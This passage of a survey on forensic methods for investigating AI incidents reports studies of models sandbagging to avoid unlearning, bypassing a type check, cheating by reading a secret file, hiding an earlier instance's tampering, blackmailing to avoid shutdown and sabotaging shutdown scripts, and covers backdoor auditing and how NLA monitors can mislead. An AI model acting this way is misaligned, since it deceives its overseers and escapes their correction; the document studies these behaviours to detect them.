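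The lens makes many errors. Even in the final layer, its ten highest-scoring words included the word the model went on to write only 67 per cent of the time. A few words scored highly on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, so the researchers deleted them from the list. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) tested the template lens on 2,400 prompts that hinted at a concept without naming it, across five models. The lens put the concept in its top ten for 21.7 per cent of prompts. Two versions of the paper's own method, which proposes candidate phrases instead of relying on a fixed list, reached 36.6 and 54.5 per cent.

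| Tool | What someone must build first | What the investigator supplies | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled texts for one concept | An activation | A probability that the concept is present |
| NLA | Two trained copies of the model | An activation | A free description |
| Activation oracle | One trained copy, using questions with known answers | One or more activations and a question | An answer |
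| Template lens | Many passages for each word on a list | An activation | A score for each word |

### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Confabulation is the most serious objection to NLAs. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, the model was processing a text about Korean historical records, and the description included a false claim that the text cited a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The wrong title still indicates the right country, dynasty and kind of document, so it can help the reconstructor approximate the original activation. Šekrst and Geld conclude that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that it describes the activation accurately.

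*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a stronger version of this. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "honest" wherever it now writes "deceptive", and the reverse, and the reconstructor swapped the words back. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but the text would mislead human readers every time. No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee what a reader will learn from the text. Training on readable summaries makes such a complete swap unlikely, but Denamganaï did find signs of a private convention in one of the two NLAs tested. The paper also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an NLA off with implausible claims. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

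False claims are common. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of their claims. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA gave it as "Kristopher Ellis" and "Scott Gellell". Yet a model that read only the NLAs' descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. The claims were checked only against the text, so a correct statement about something the model represented but the text didn't mention could count as unsupported.

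Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They slowed the increase by rewarding descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations, not just for landing near one of them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made checkable claims considerably more accurate, but when they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

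Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes are more reliable than details and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several tokens. Deleting a true claim also harms reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to use for judging single claims. These findings all come from claims about the text. They may not apply to claims about the model's reasoning, which investigators mostly want to know about but have nothing to check against.

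Denamganaï tested more directly whether the descriptions help a reader reject a false account. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model had to pick the true account from among versions with one or two claims changed. Scores were scaled so that 0 matches the reader's performance with mismatched evidence and 100 is perfect. Using the NLA's descriptions, the reader scored 12 for one monitored model and about 25 for the other, compared with 92 to 100 using the transcript. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from.

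That comparison favours the transcript, because every answer could be determined from it. Denamganaï therefore also tested a question that the transcript can't settle, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but readers of the NLA's descriptions recovered little of it, and an activation oracle also did worse than the probe. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test, in which scores stopped improving early in training. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe result is evidence against this explanation, although the probe was fitted to different models.

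The same weakness probably helps explain why, in the experiments described in the first section, agents with these tools predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than agents with only the transcript. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that the NLA's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases where an edit changed the model's behaviour. The output usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them.

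NLAs can still reveal information that is missing from a model's answers. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to name the native language of an essay's author, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the questions, it did better with descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text itself. An investigator can reasonably use an NLA to find leads, then test those leads by fitting a probe or changing the model's activations.

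### When two tools agree

Anthropic used both NLAs and the template lens on the transcripts of the Claude incidents. It acknowledges that NLAs can confabulate and that the template lens only scores single words, but regards it as meaningful evidence when both indicate similar concepts, because the tools fail in different ways. The template lens can't produce a made-up narrative, and a word that it scores highly everywhere is unlikely to appear by chance in an NLA's description of the same token.

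Agreement between the two tools is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Suppose each tool wrongly indicates "simulation" at 10 per cent of tokens. Both will be wrong at 1 per cent of tokens if their errors are independent, but could both be wrong at nearly 10 per cent if they are only responding to the topic of a transcript that keeps discussing simulations. Some shared error is likely because both tools read the same activations. Running them on similar transcripts where the suspected thought is absent would show how often they are wrong together.

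The investigator should also choose the words to look for in advance, because with 12,700 words to score and several paragraphs of description per token, some word will nearly always match. Even a well-controlled match is evidence only that the activation encoded a concept. Showing that the concept influenced the action still requires an experiment on the model.

### What the investigator needs

All these tools need activations from the right layer, either saved during the original run or recomputed by feeding the recorded transcript through the weights. Recomputing them requires the complete context and the same model version, as replay does. Small rounding differences should matter less here than in replay, because the model doesn't have to generate the text again.

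The investigator also needs a reader made for that model. Building one requires running the model on large amounts of text, so an outsider can do little with a saved activation from a private model unless the provider supplies a reader or access to the weights. Readers seem to transfer between closely related versions of a model. Karvonen and colleagues apply oracles trained on an original model to further-trained variants, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer for NLAs, though they did not study it carefully. A linear probe is less demanding and could even work on the jumbled activations that Schneider and Breitinger assume, provided the order stays fixed and the investigator can run labelled texts through the system, because fitting a probe doesn't depend on the order of the numbers.

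NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they generate about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and an agent's run can be far longer. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging helped to reveal that a model had made up a record, because the signs were spread over the whole invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at one position. An investigator who uses averages to search a long transcript could therefore miss information that was present in the activations only briefly before the harmful act.

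## Inferring how a model was trained from its weights

An investigator may obtain a model's weights without any record of how they were trained. The regulator in the financial case would be in this position if the provider handed over the model but withheld its data. The weights can still provide evidence about what the last part of training changed, whether the training data included a particular text, and which earlier model this one came from. Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparisons, so it depends on what else the investigator has.

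### What the last stretch of training changed

Model diffing compares a model with a reference model to find what a stretch of training changed. The best reference is the same model just before that stretch. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives billions of small numbers with no obvious meaning, so several methods instead compare what the two models compute.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It uses text that has nothing to do with the training under investigation:

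1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens.
2. At each position, subtract the reference model's activation from the later model's, and average the result over all the passages.
3. Insert the average difference, suitably scaled, into a prompt that merely repeats tokens, and note which tokens the model predicts next.
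4. Add a multiple of the difference to the later model's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests, and read the answers. The multiple should be as large as possible without making the answers incoherent.

One test model had been trained on risky financial advice. Step 3 returned words such as "stocks" and "investments". In step 4, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

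Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to identify what each of 33 models had been trained on. The models had learned false facts, bad advice, a preference for cats or a secret word. Other agents could only question the two versions of each model.

| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Found the broad objective | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
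| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With ADL, the agent was over twice as good at identifying the broad objective and, by the paper's count, over 30 times as good at identifying the details. The second ratio is unstable because the agent without ADL got the details right in only 1 per cent of runs, which is one or two successes across 33 models with five runs each.

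The method works because narrow training data has a constant theme, so a constant bias towards that theme helps a model predict the data. When Minder and colleagues cancelled the difference inside three models, all three got worse at predicting their training texts, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Varied training data weakens the effect. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts made the traces much fainter, and with equal amounts of each, the agents mostly failed. Broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. In the financial case, the poisoned examples would probably be a small part of a varied dataset, so finding nothing with ADL would not rule out poisoning.

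In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) got better results with diluted data by comparing the two models' scores for each possible next token. They took the first 30 positions of 1,000 unrelated texts, listed the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counted how often each one recurred. This beat ADL at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated texts for each training text.

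Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what automated graders reward, and then to conceal them. The resulting list included words related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "chocolate". Kocher and colleagues already knew the beliefs, but an investigator who saw "chocolate" would still have to find out what the model had learned about it. The list also depends on the choice of text, since colour words connected with a belief about Spanish answers came up when they used Spanish or multilingual text. Diff Mining doesn't need the weights if a service reveals its token scores, but both models must split text into tokens the same way.

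### Isolating and amplifying the change

An investigator with both sets of weights can also look for the dominant pattern in the difference between them. Suppose one small layer has these weights:

- before: (1.0, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7)
- after: (1.5, 0.6) and (0.7, 1.2)
- difference: (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5)

Singular value decomposition splits any such table into simple patterns, ordered by strength. Here the stronger pattern, with strength 0.9, has 0.45 in all four places. The weaker one, with strength 0.1, is (0.05, −0.05) and (−0.05, 0.05). The two add up to the full difference. The stronger pattern affects the output when both inputs rise together, but not when one rises as much as the other falls. Adding only this pattern to the old weights gives (1.45, 0.65) and (0.75, 1.15), a model with the main change and little else.

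*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) applies this truncation to 56 models with planted behaviours that they don't reveal when asked. Truncation improved substantially on earlier methods for models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but hardly helped with models that had learned it from example conversations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who built the 56 models, had already found in *AuditBench* that the document-trained ones, where truncation helped most, were easier to audit.

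Two other results suggest that weight differences reveal some kinds of change but not others. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), a different method based on singular value decomposition scored 0.456 at recognising backdoor training, where guessing would score 0.5. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that a language model reading a one-page summary of a weight change found most hidden rules of one type but missed most rules of other types.

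Amplification looks for behaviour that is too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates the change in the models' token scores:

amplified score = after + α(after − before)

where α sets the strength. Suppose that before training, a refusal scored 9 points above a harmful answer, and that it now scores 8 points above it. The model gives the harmful answer about once in 3,000 attempts. With α = 5, the lead shrinks to 3 points and the harmful answer appears about once in 21 attempts.

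In one experiment, bad medical advice made up 5 per cent of a small model's training data. The model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage once in 10,000 attempts, or once in 30 with amplification. Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, so an investigator should use it to find leads and then look for the behaviour in the unaltered model.

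Most of these models had trained on narrow or deliberately contaminated data, but Goodfire also tested an ordinary training run of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Before the last stage of training, the model refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, and afterwards it complied once in 100. When 5 per cent of that stage was complete, the model still refused every time under ordinary sampling, but with amplification it complied once in 25 attempts. Amplification can therefore reveal the effects of broad training too, at least for a request where the behaviour is already known to change.

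All of these methods need a second model to subtract, although a rough substitute may be enough. For models trained on false facts, ADL agents did about as well when the reference was the raw model from before any chat training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a form of amplification that can use a model instructed to behave safely as its reference. That would probably expose unsafe behaviour better than it would expose other kinds of change. If a suspect supplies the reference and it already contains the planted behaviour, the subtraction removes the evidence.

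### Whether the training data included a particular text

Membership inference tries to establish whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it, so the test starts with the loss, the average of −log(probability) over the text's tokens. A low loss isn't enough to show that the text was in the training data, because any model will predict a standard legal disclaimer well.

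The likelihood-ratio test, known as LiRA, corrects for this. As *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) explains, the tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and fits a bell curve to each group's losses. For a suspect model with loss ℓ, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = N(ℓ; μ_in, σ_in) / N(ℓ; μ_out, σ_out)

where N is the height of a bell curve with the given average μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose the losses average 2.0 with the text and 2.2 without it, and both standard deviations are 0.2. A suspect loss of 1.8 gives a ratio of about 4.5, so that loss is 4.5 times as probable if the model trained on the text. A loss of 2.0 gives only 1.6.

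Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to test at scale whether an attack can tell if a text was in a model's training data. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a text from the training data above one that was not in it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under typical training conditions the score stayed below 0.7, and for their largest model, with about a billion weights, it was 0.553. The score rose with repeated training on the same data, in one model from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

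For many texts, the verdict could flip with the random seed that set the order of the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data for one model, 287 were not in the training data, even though half of all the candidates were. If only one candidate in 100 had been in the training data, about 2 per cent of the texts above the same cutoff would be training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise finds that LiRA is more useful for ranking candidates than for identifying a few of them as training data.

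An investigator without the developer's data and training recipe can't train matching reference models. Methods that need less compute use only the suspect model's token probabilities. Some of their early results looked good because the texts known to be in the training data were older than the others, so a method could succeed by telling old text from new. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by matching the two groups on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier given only the words then did no better than guessing. The best of 18 methods scored 0.68, and scores changed by up to 0.42 when the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups.

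Detecting whether a text was in the training data is hard partly because a large model sees most texts about once, among many near-copies. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that detection is close to impossible for a single text, but much easier for a whole dataset, where weak signals can be combined. Suppose texts from the training data score 0.1 standard deviations higher on average than similar texts from elsewhere. That difference is almost useless for classifying one text. But with 2,000 independent texts in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.1 is unlikely to be chance.

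Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, provide tests for single documents and whole collections. For a single document, they count how many of n documents known to be absent from the training data score at least as high, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (n + 1)

They can also flag suspicious documents while limiting the expected share of false accusations. If four documents have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.2 and 0.6, and the limit is 10 per cent, the procedure flags the first two. The second qualifies because 0.04 is below 2/4 × 0.1 = 0.05.

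These guarantees hold only if the comparison documents resemble the suspect ones in every way that affects the score. To fit the scoring rule, Niu and colleagues also need some documents for which they know whether each was in the training data. For the last round of training, they also need access to the model as it was before that round. A publisher might have suitable unpublished drafts, but a regulator without training records may have no way to confirm that any document was absent from the training data.

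*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three dataset-level methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. On Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, the standard method got 28 of 32 results right when the comparison texts came from the same source as the suspect texts. It produced false positives when the two sets differed. A dataset-level claim is therefore much stronger than a claim about one document, but only when the comparison texts closely match the suspect texts.

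### Whether one model descends from another

Evidence that one model descends from another can be far more conclusive. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from independent random weights. The method relies on the order of neurons within a layer being arbitrary. In the toy network from the first section, swapping the two neurons, along with the weights that the last neuron applies to them, would leave every output unchanged. The random starting weights determine the order, and further training normally preserves it.

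The test pairs neurons one-to-one between two models by similarity. If the models are related, each neuron tends to pair with the one in the same position in the other model, whereas if they are independent, the pairing is random. Ten neurons would all pair in the right order by chance only once in about 3.6 million cases, and real layers have thousands of neurons. Zhu and colleagues measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, convert that into a p-value for each layer, and combine the p-values.

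A statistical test that compares models' weights correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models of the same design. For the pairs involving Llama 2 7B, the p-values were smaller than the smallest number the computer could represent, even though one of its descendants, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion further tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, came from Llama 2 70B. Comparing outputs was less reliable, since Code Llama's outputs differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models' outputs did.

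The test classifies two models as independent if they were trained on the same data from different random weights. It also can't detect that one model was trained to imitate another's answers. A positive result doesn't show which model came first, or whether both were derived from a third.

Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its neurons after training, which defeats the basic test without affecting the outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version. In many language models, each neuron in certain layers multiplies two values computed from separate sets of weights, so a shuffle has to move both sets together. The second version matches neurons between the two models once using each set, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no proven error rate, but its output behaved as a valid p-value should on 141 independent model pairs. The test still worked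 after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch.

These tests need the weights of both models. If the suspect is available only through a service, the developer of the possible parent can instead use the order in which the parent saw its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models predict text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. The test measures how well the suspect predicts a sample of the parent's training texts and checks whether it tends to predict the later ones better. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should show no such trend, whatever data it was trained on.

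The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over many texts. In tests on more than 40 further-trained models, the p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. Three of those six were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also showed that a widely used Pythia model had been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one in its documentation. Kuditipudi and colleagues needed several hundred thousand tokens when they had only the suspect model's written output, or a few hundred if they could repeat the last part of the parent model's training on reshuffled data.

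Subtracting the predictions of an unrelated reference model cut the text needed by about a factor of ten, but the test works without one. It does require a candidate parent whose training order is known, and few developers publish that order. If the candidate is an open model and the test is positive, the investigator can also use it as a reference for model diffing, although the difference will include all later changes to the suspect.

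### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

If investigators later obtain the training data, they may be able to find the examples that caused a particular behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) does this for an accidental fault in OLMo 2 7B. In one stage of training, each example consisted of a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. After this stage, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

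Goodfire took 150 such requests and ran the old refusal and the new harmful answer to each through the earlier version of the model. Subtracting the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaging over the requests, gives a direction b that represents the change in behaviour. For each training example, the same subtraction between the preferred and rejected answers gives a direction d. The examples are then ranked by

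similarity = b·d / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

which is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. At the top were examples in which the preferred answer complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected one refused.

Similarity alone doesn't prove that these examples caused the fault, so Goodfire changed the data and repeated the training. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 examples cut the model's harmful answers by 63 per cent, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those examples cut them by 78 per cent. Twenty other language models had written the answers in the data, and removing the material from the worst four cut harmful answers by 84 per cent. Once the direction was available, ranking all the examples cost about $30 in computing time, not counting retraining, while two rival methods cost $320 and $500.

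This is stronger evidence about broad training than the ADL results, because nobody planted the fault and the dataset was large and varied. But Goodfire already knew what behaviour to look for. Removing 8 per cent of the data also left more than a third of the harmful answers, so the method identified a type of example rather than a few examples that caused the behaviour. The rival methods did better for the smallest removals.

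The procedure needs the earlier version of the model as well as the training data. In the financial case, the regulator would have to get both from the provider, which could leave out the poisoned examples. The regulator could partly check for this by retraining the earlier version on the supplied data. If the fraudulent steering did not reappear, either the data was incomplete or the provider had not trained the model the way it said.

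## Finding the cause of an action from transcripts and repeated runs

Goodfire confirmed which data had caused a fault by changing the data and retraining the model. An investigator who has a transcript and can still run the model can test the cause of a single action in a similar way, with far less computation. They change one thing the model read or wrote, run the model many times, and count how often it still takes the action. They don't need the weights, activations or training data. The firm in the financial case could do this through the provider's ordinary service, if the provider still offered the version that had made the transaction.

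### One action, many motives

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment from a mistake by what the model knew, which no log records directly. If an agent deleted a monitoring script, the log would look the same whether the agent took the script for leftover test code, believed the user wanted it gone, or meant to escape oversight.

The post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have harmless explanations. In one, testers fed Claude Opus 4.5 fake search results that defamed Anthropic, and the model made up different results. This looked like deception, but Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the fake results for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore.

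In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths. Kimi often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, and the post concludes that the cause was poor judgement. But a model that was knowingly cheating might also stop if the question made it think someone was checking.

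The ten cases were chosen to show that alarming behaviour can be harmless, so they don't show how often it is. Several of the explanations also came from the companies that built the models.

### From reading to prediction

*Model Incrimination*, by Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes a protocol for choosing between such explanations:

1. Read the chain of thought in many runs and list the explanations it suggests.
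2. Work out what each explanation predicts, preferably something that its rivals don't.
3. Edit the prompt or the files to test the prediction, then run the model many times.
4. Look for agreement between tests that have different weaknesses.

Nobody knows the true cause, so the last step is a substitute for an answer key. Aditya and Gerson, the paper's first two authors, describe several investigations in detail. In one, DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, took an arithmetic test. A documentation file stated that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50 per cent, and would train it to unlearn what it knew. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5 per cent of runs.

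This could be self-preservation, but R1's chain of thought showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. If confusion was the cause, making the user's intent clear should stop the behaviour even with the threat still in force. Aditya and Gerson marked the passage as a note for developers that the model was not supposed to see, and R1's rate fell to 4.2 per cent. The same edits cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6 per cent to zero, but Aditya and Gerson are less sure why, because they couldn't read o3's full chain of thought.

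The result supports confusion as the explanation, but the edits also made the documentation longer and moved the threat into a list of past changes, so R1 may have attended less to the threat. Side effects like this are common with the method, and Aditya and Gerson recommend reading the new runs to see how the model interpreted each edit.

One cause can also mask another. In another test, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money, and found a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model warned the investors in 65 per cent of runs. Replacing the review with a mundane document cut the rate to zero, which confirmed that the model was reacting to the surveillance. Removing only the ethically troubling parts cut the rate to 35 per cent.

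Moving the company's operations from Myanmar to Sweden seemed to make little difference, lowering the rate from 65 to 59 per cent. But after Aditya and Gerson removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered it from 19 to 3 per cent. When any of several reasons is enough to produce an action, removing one may have almost no effect. In the financial case, if a corrupt document and the poisoned training could each have produced the steering, the firm could remove the document, see no change and wrongly rule it out as a cause.

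### The agent that avoided extra work

The protocol's limits are clearest in a case where Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts. Its task was to add an automatic check for type errors (uses of the wrong kind of data) to a software library, then commit a small file (save it to the project's history). The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs. Its chain of thought included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

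If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should use fewer workarounds when there are fewer errors to fix. The workaround rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors.

The main rival explanation was that Kimi sometimes thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have said to leave them alone when asked in the third person what should be done in the same situation, but it never did. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of answers collected. If the misunderstanding affected 13 per cent of answers, the chance of not seeing it would be about 6 per cent with 20 answers, but only about 1 in 1,000 with 50.

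A model's answer to a third-person question may also not reveal how it understood the situation during the run. In another of Aditya and Gerson's tests, Kimi had to find a secret number from unreliable clues and often cheated by reading the file that contained it. When they asked it afterwards whether this was a legitimate solution, it said yes about 80 per cent of the time, but it never said yes when they asked in the third person. They interpret the difference as rationalisation.

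Next, the researchers tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove of the shortcut. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. Only a broad review would find the shortcut. If Kimi were trying to hide the shortcut, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after taking it than after fixing the errors, but the researchers never saw this.

This null result is weak evidence of innocence. Kimi may have suspected a test or misunderstood the options, or it may have known that the shortcut was wrong but been unwilling to hide it. If the test exposed only one in five models that knew they were doing wrong, a null result would lower the probability of misalignment only from 50 to about 44 per cent. The post advises investigators to change their minds very little after a failed prediction, unless they have shown that the test would have detected the behaviour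 if it were present.

The post concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but says this could easily be wrong. Kimi's claim that its approach was more proper than the user's is slight evidence of misalignment, because it suggests the model had noticed that the two approaches differed.

### Resampling from a point in the transcript

Editing the environment tests the effect of what a model read. To test the effect of what it wrote, an investigator can keep the transcript up to a chosen sentence and let the model continue from there many times. The effect of sentence Sᵢ on action A is the change in how often the action follows:

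Δᵢ = p(A | S₁ … Sᵢ) − p(A | S₁ … Sᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the financial assistant wrote "The client has already agreed" before making the unauthorised transaction. It makes the transaction in 60 of 100 runs that continue from just after this sentence, and in 45 of 100 that continue from just before it. The estimated effect is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. With n runs in each group, the standard error is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n) = √(0.0024 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.07

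so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.29. The sentence probably matters, but it could matter a lot or hardly at all. With 1,000 runs in each group, the interval would be about 0.11 to 0.19.

Sampling error becomes a bigger problem when an investigator tests every sentence and reports the highest scores. In one of Aditya and Gerson's tests, R1 found a note apparently written by an earlier instance of itself. In the note, the earlier instance admitted replacing the questions in a maths test with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then filled in a form about whether it had seen anything suspicious, and it answered no in 46.9 per cent of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, the figure was 7.4 per cent.

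Aditya and Gerson resampled two of the transcripts, starting 50 runs before and 50 after each sentence. The highest score in the dishonest transcript was 0.207, for a sentence about the earlier instance's tampering. With that many runs, the standard error can be as large as 0.1, so the highest of dozens of scores could reach 0.2 by chance. In a different experiment, which gives better evidence, they resampled every sentence R1 wrote about the earlier instance until it wrote something else. The rate of false answers fell from 46.9 to 33.0 per cent, so such sentences seem to be one cause among several.

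Resampling 100 times from each of 300 sentences takes 30,000 runs. To use fewer runs on long agent transcripts, the post suggests something like a binary search. The investigator resamples from the middle, then from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This would narrow 64 turns to one in about six steps, but it works well only if the likelihood of the action changes sharply at one point.

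The change may also come long before the model mentions the action. In the secret-number test, when Kimi's first chain of thought mentioned the idea of cheating, it usually came near the end. But when Aditya and Gerson had Kimi continue from two different opening paragraphs, it cheated in 65.3 per cent of runs from one and 37.7 per cent from the other. An investigator who began resampling at the first mention of cheating would have missed this difference.

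### Blackmail and stated motives

In the best-known test of harmful behaviour by agents, an email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes how 16 leading models behaved in scenarios like this. It charts blackmail rates for five of them, and Claude Opus 4 had the highest, at 96 per cent. Models sometimes write that their survival comes first, which makes self-preservation look like the motive.

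In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such sentences lead to blackmail. From each of four open models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail, and they ran 100 continuations per sentence. Because a model may express a deleted sentence's idea again a few lines later, they resampled until nothing similar appeared in the rest of the text. They then compared the model's final actions with those in runs that kept the sentence.

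Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. Macar and colleagues measured the change as a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means that the two distributions of outcomes are identical. For a yes-or-no choice with a rate near 50 per cent, that is a change of two to four percentage points. Removing sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about his affair, had a larger effect.

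This is good evidence that the written sentences were not driving the blackmail, at least in this scenario. It is weaker evidence about self-preservation itself, which could influence a model without appearing in its text. Macar and colleagues raise the same caveat.

Part of the cause was an instruction in the prompt to analyse what the model's situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Hopman and colleagues, who found that removing this instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86 to 18 per cent. The instruction doesn't mention blackmail, and the post presents the result as a sign that an innocent-looking line pushed the model into drastic action. But the line might instead have drawn attention to goals that the model already had. Removing it showed that the instruction mattered, but not which explanation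 is right or why the model still resorted to blackmail 18 per cent of the time.

These percentages also depend on how a judge, usually another language model, classifies each run. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports a check of 30 runs that found five disagreements over these labels. In three of them, the judge had counted a polite request from the model as a threat.

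The scenario is now more useful for developing methods than for describing current models. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have substantially reduced this kind of behaviour in their models.

Macar and colleagues also tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand, or borrowed from other chains of thought, changed the blackmail rate only slightly and unpredictably. An inserted sentence often doesn't fit the model's reasoning, so the model continues as if it weren't there or soon contradicts it. Sampling until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

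The immediate effects differed less. Handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in the next few lines 64.7 per cent of the time, against 67.4 per cent for the model's own sentences. The advantage of resampling therefore appears mainly in the final action. An investigator who inserts a thought by hand and sees no change shouldn't conclude that the thought is irrelevant.

### Resistance to being shut down

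Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated this by building a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After a few problems, a message warned the model that requesting another problem would shut the machine down. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately. They ran each version 1,000 times.

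| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Warning at the start that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

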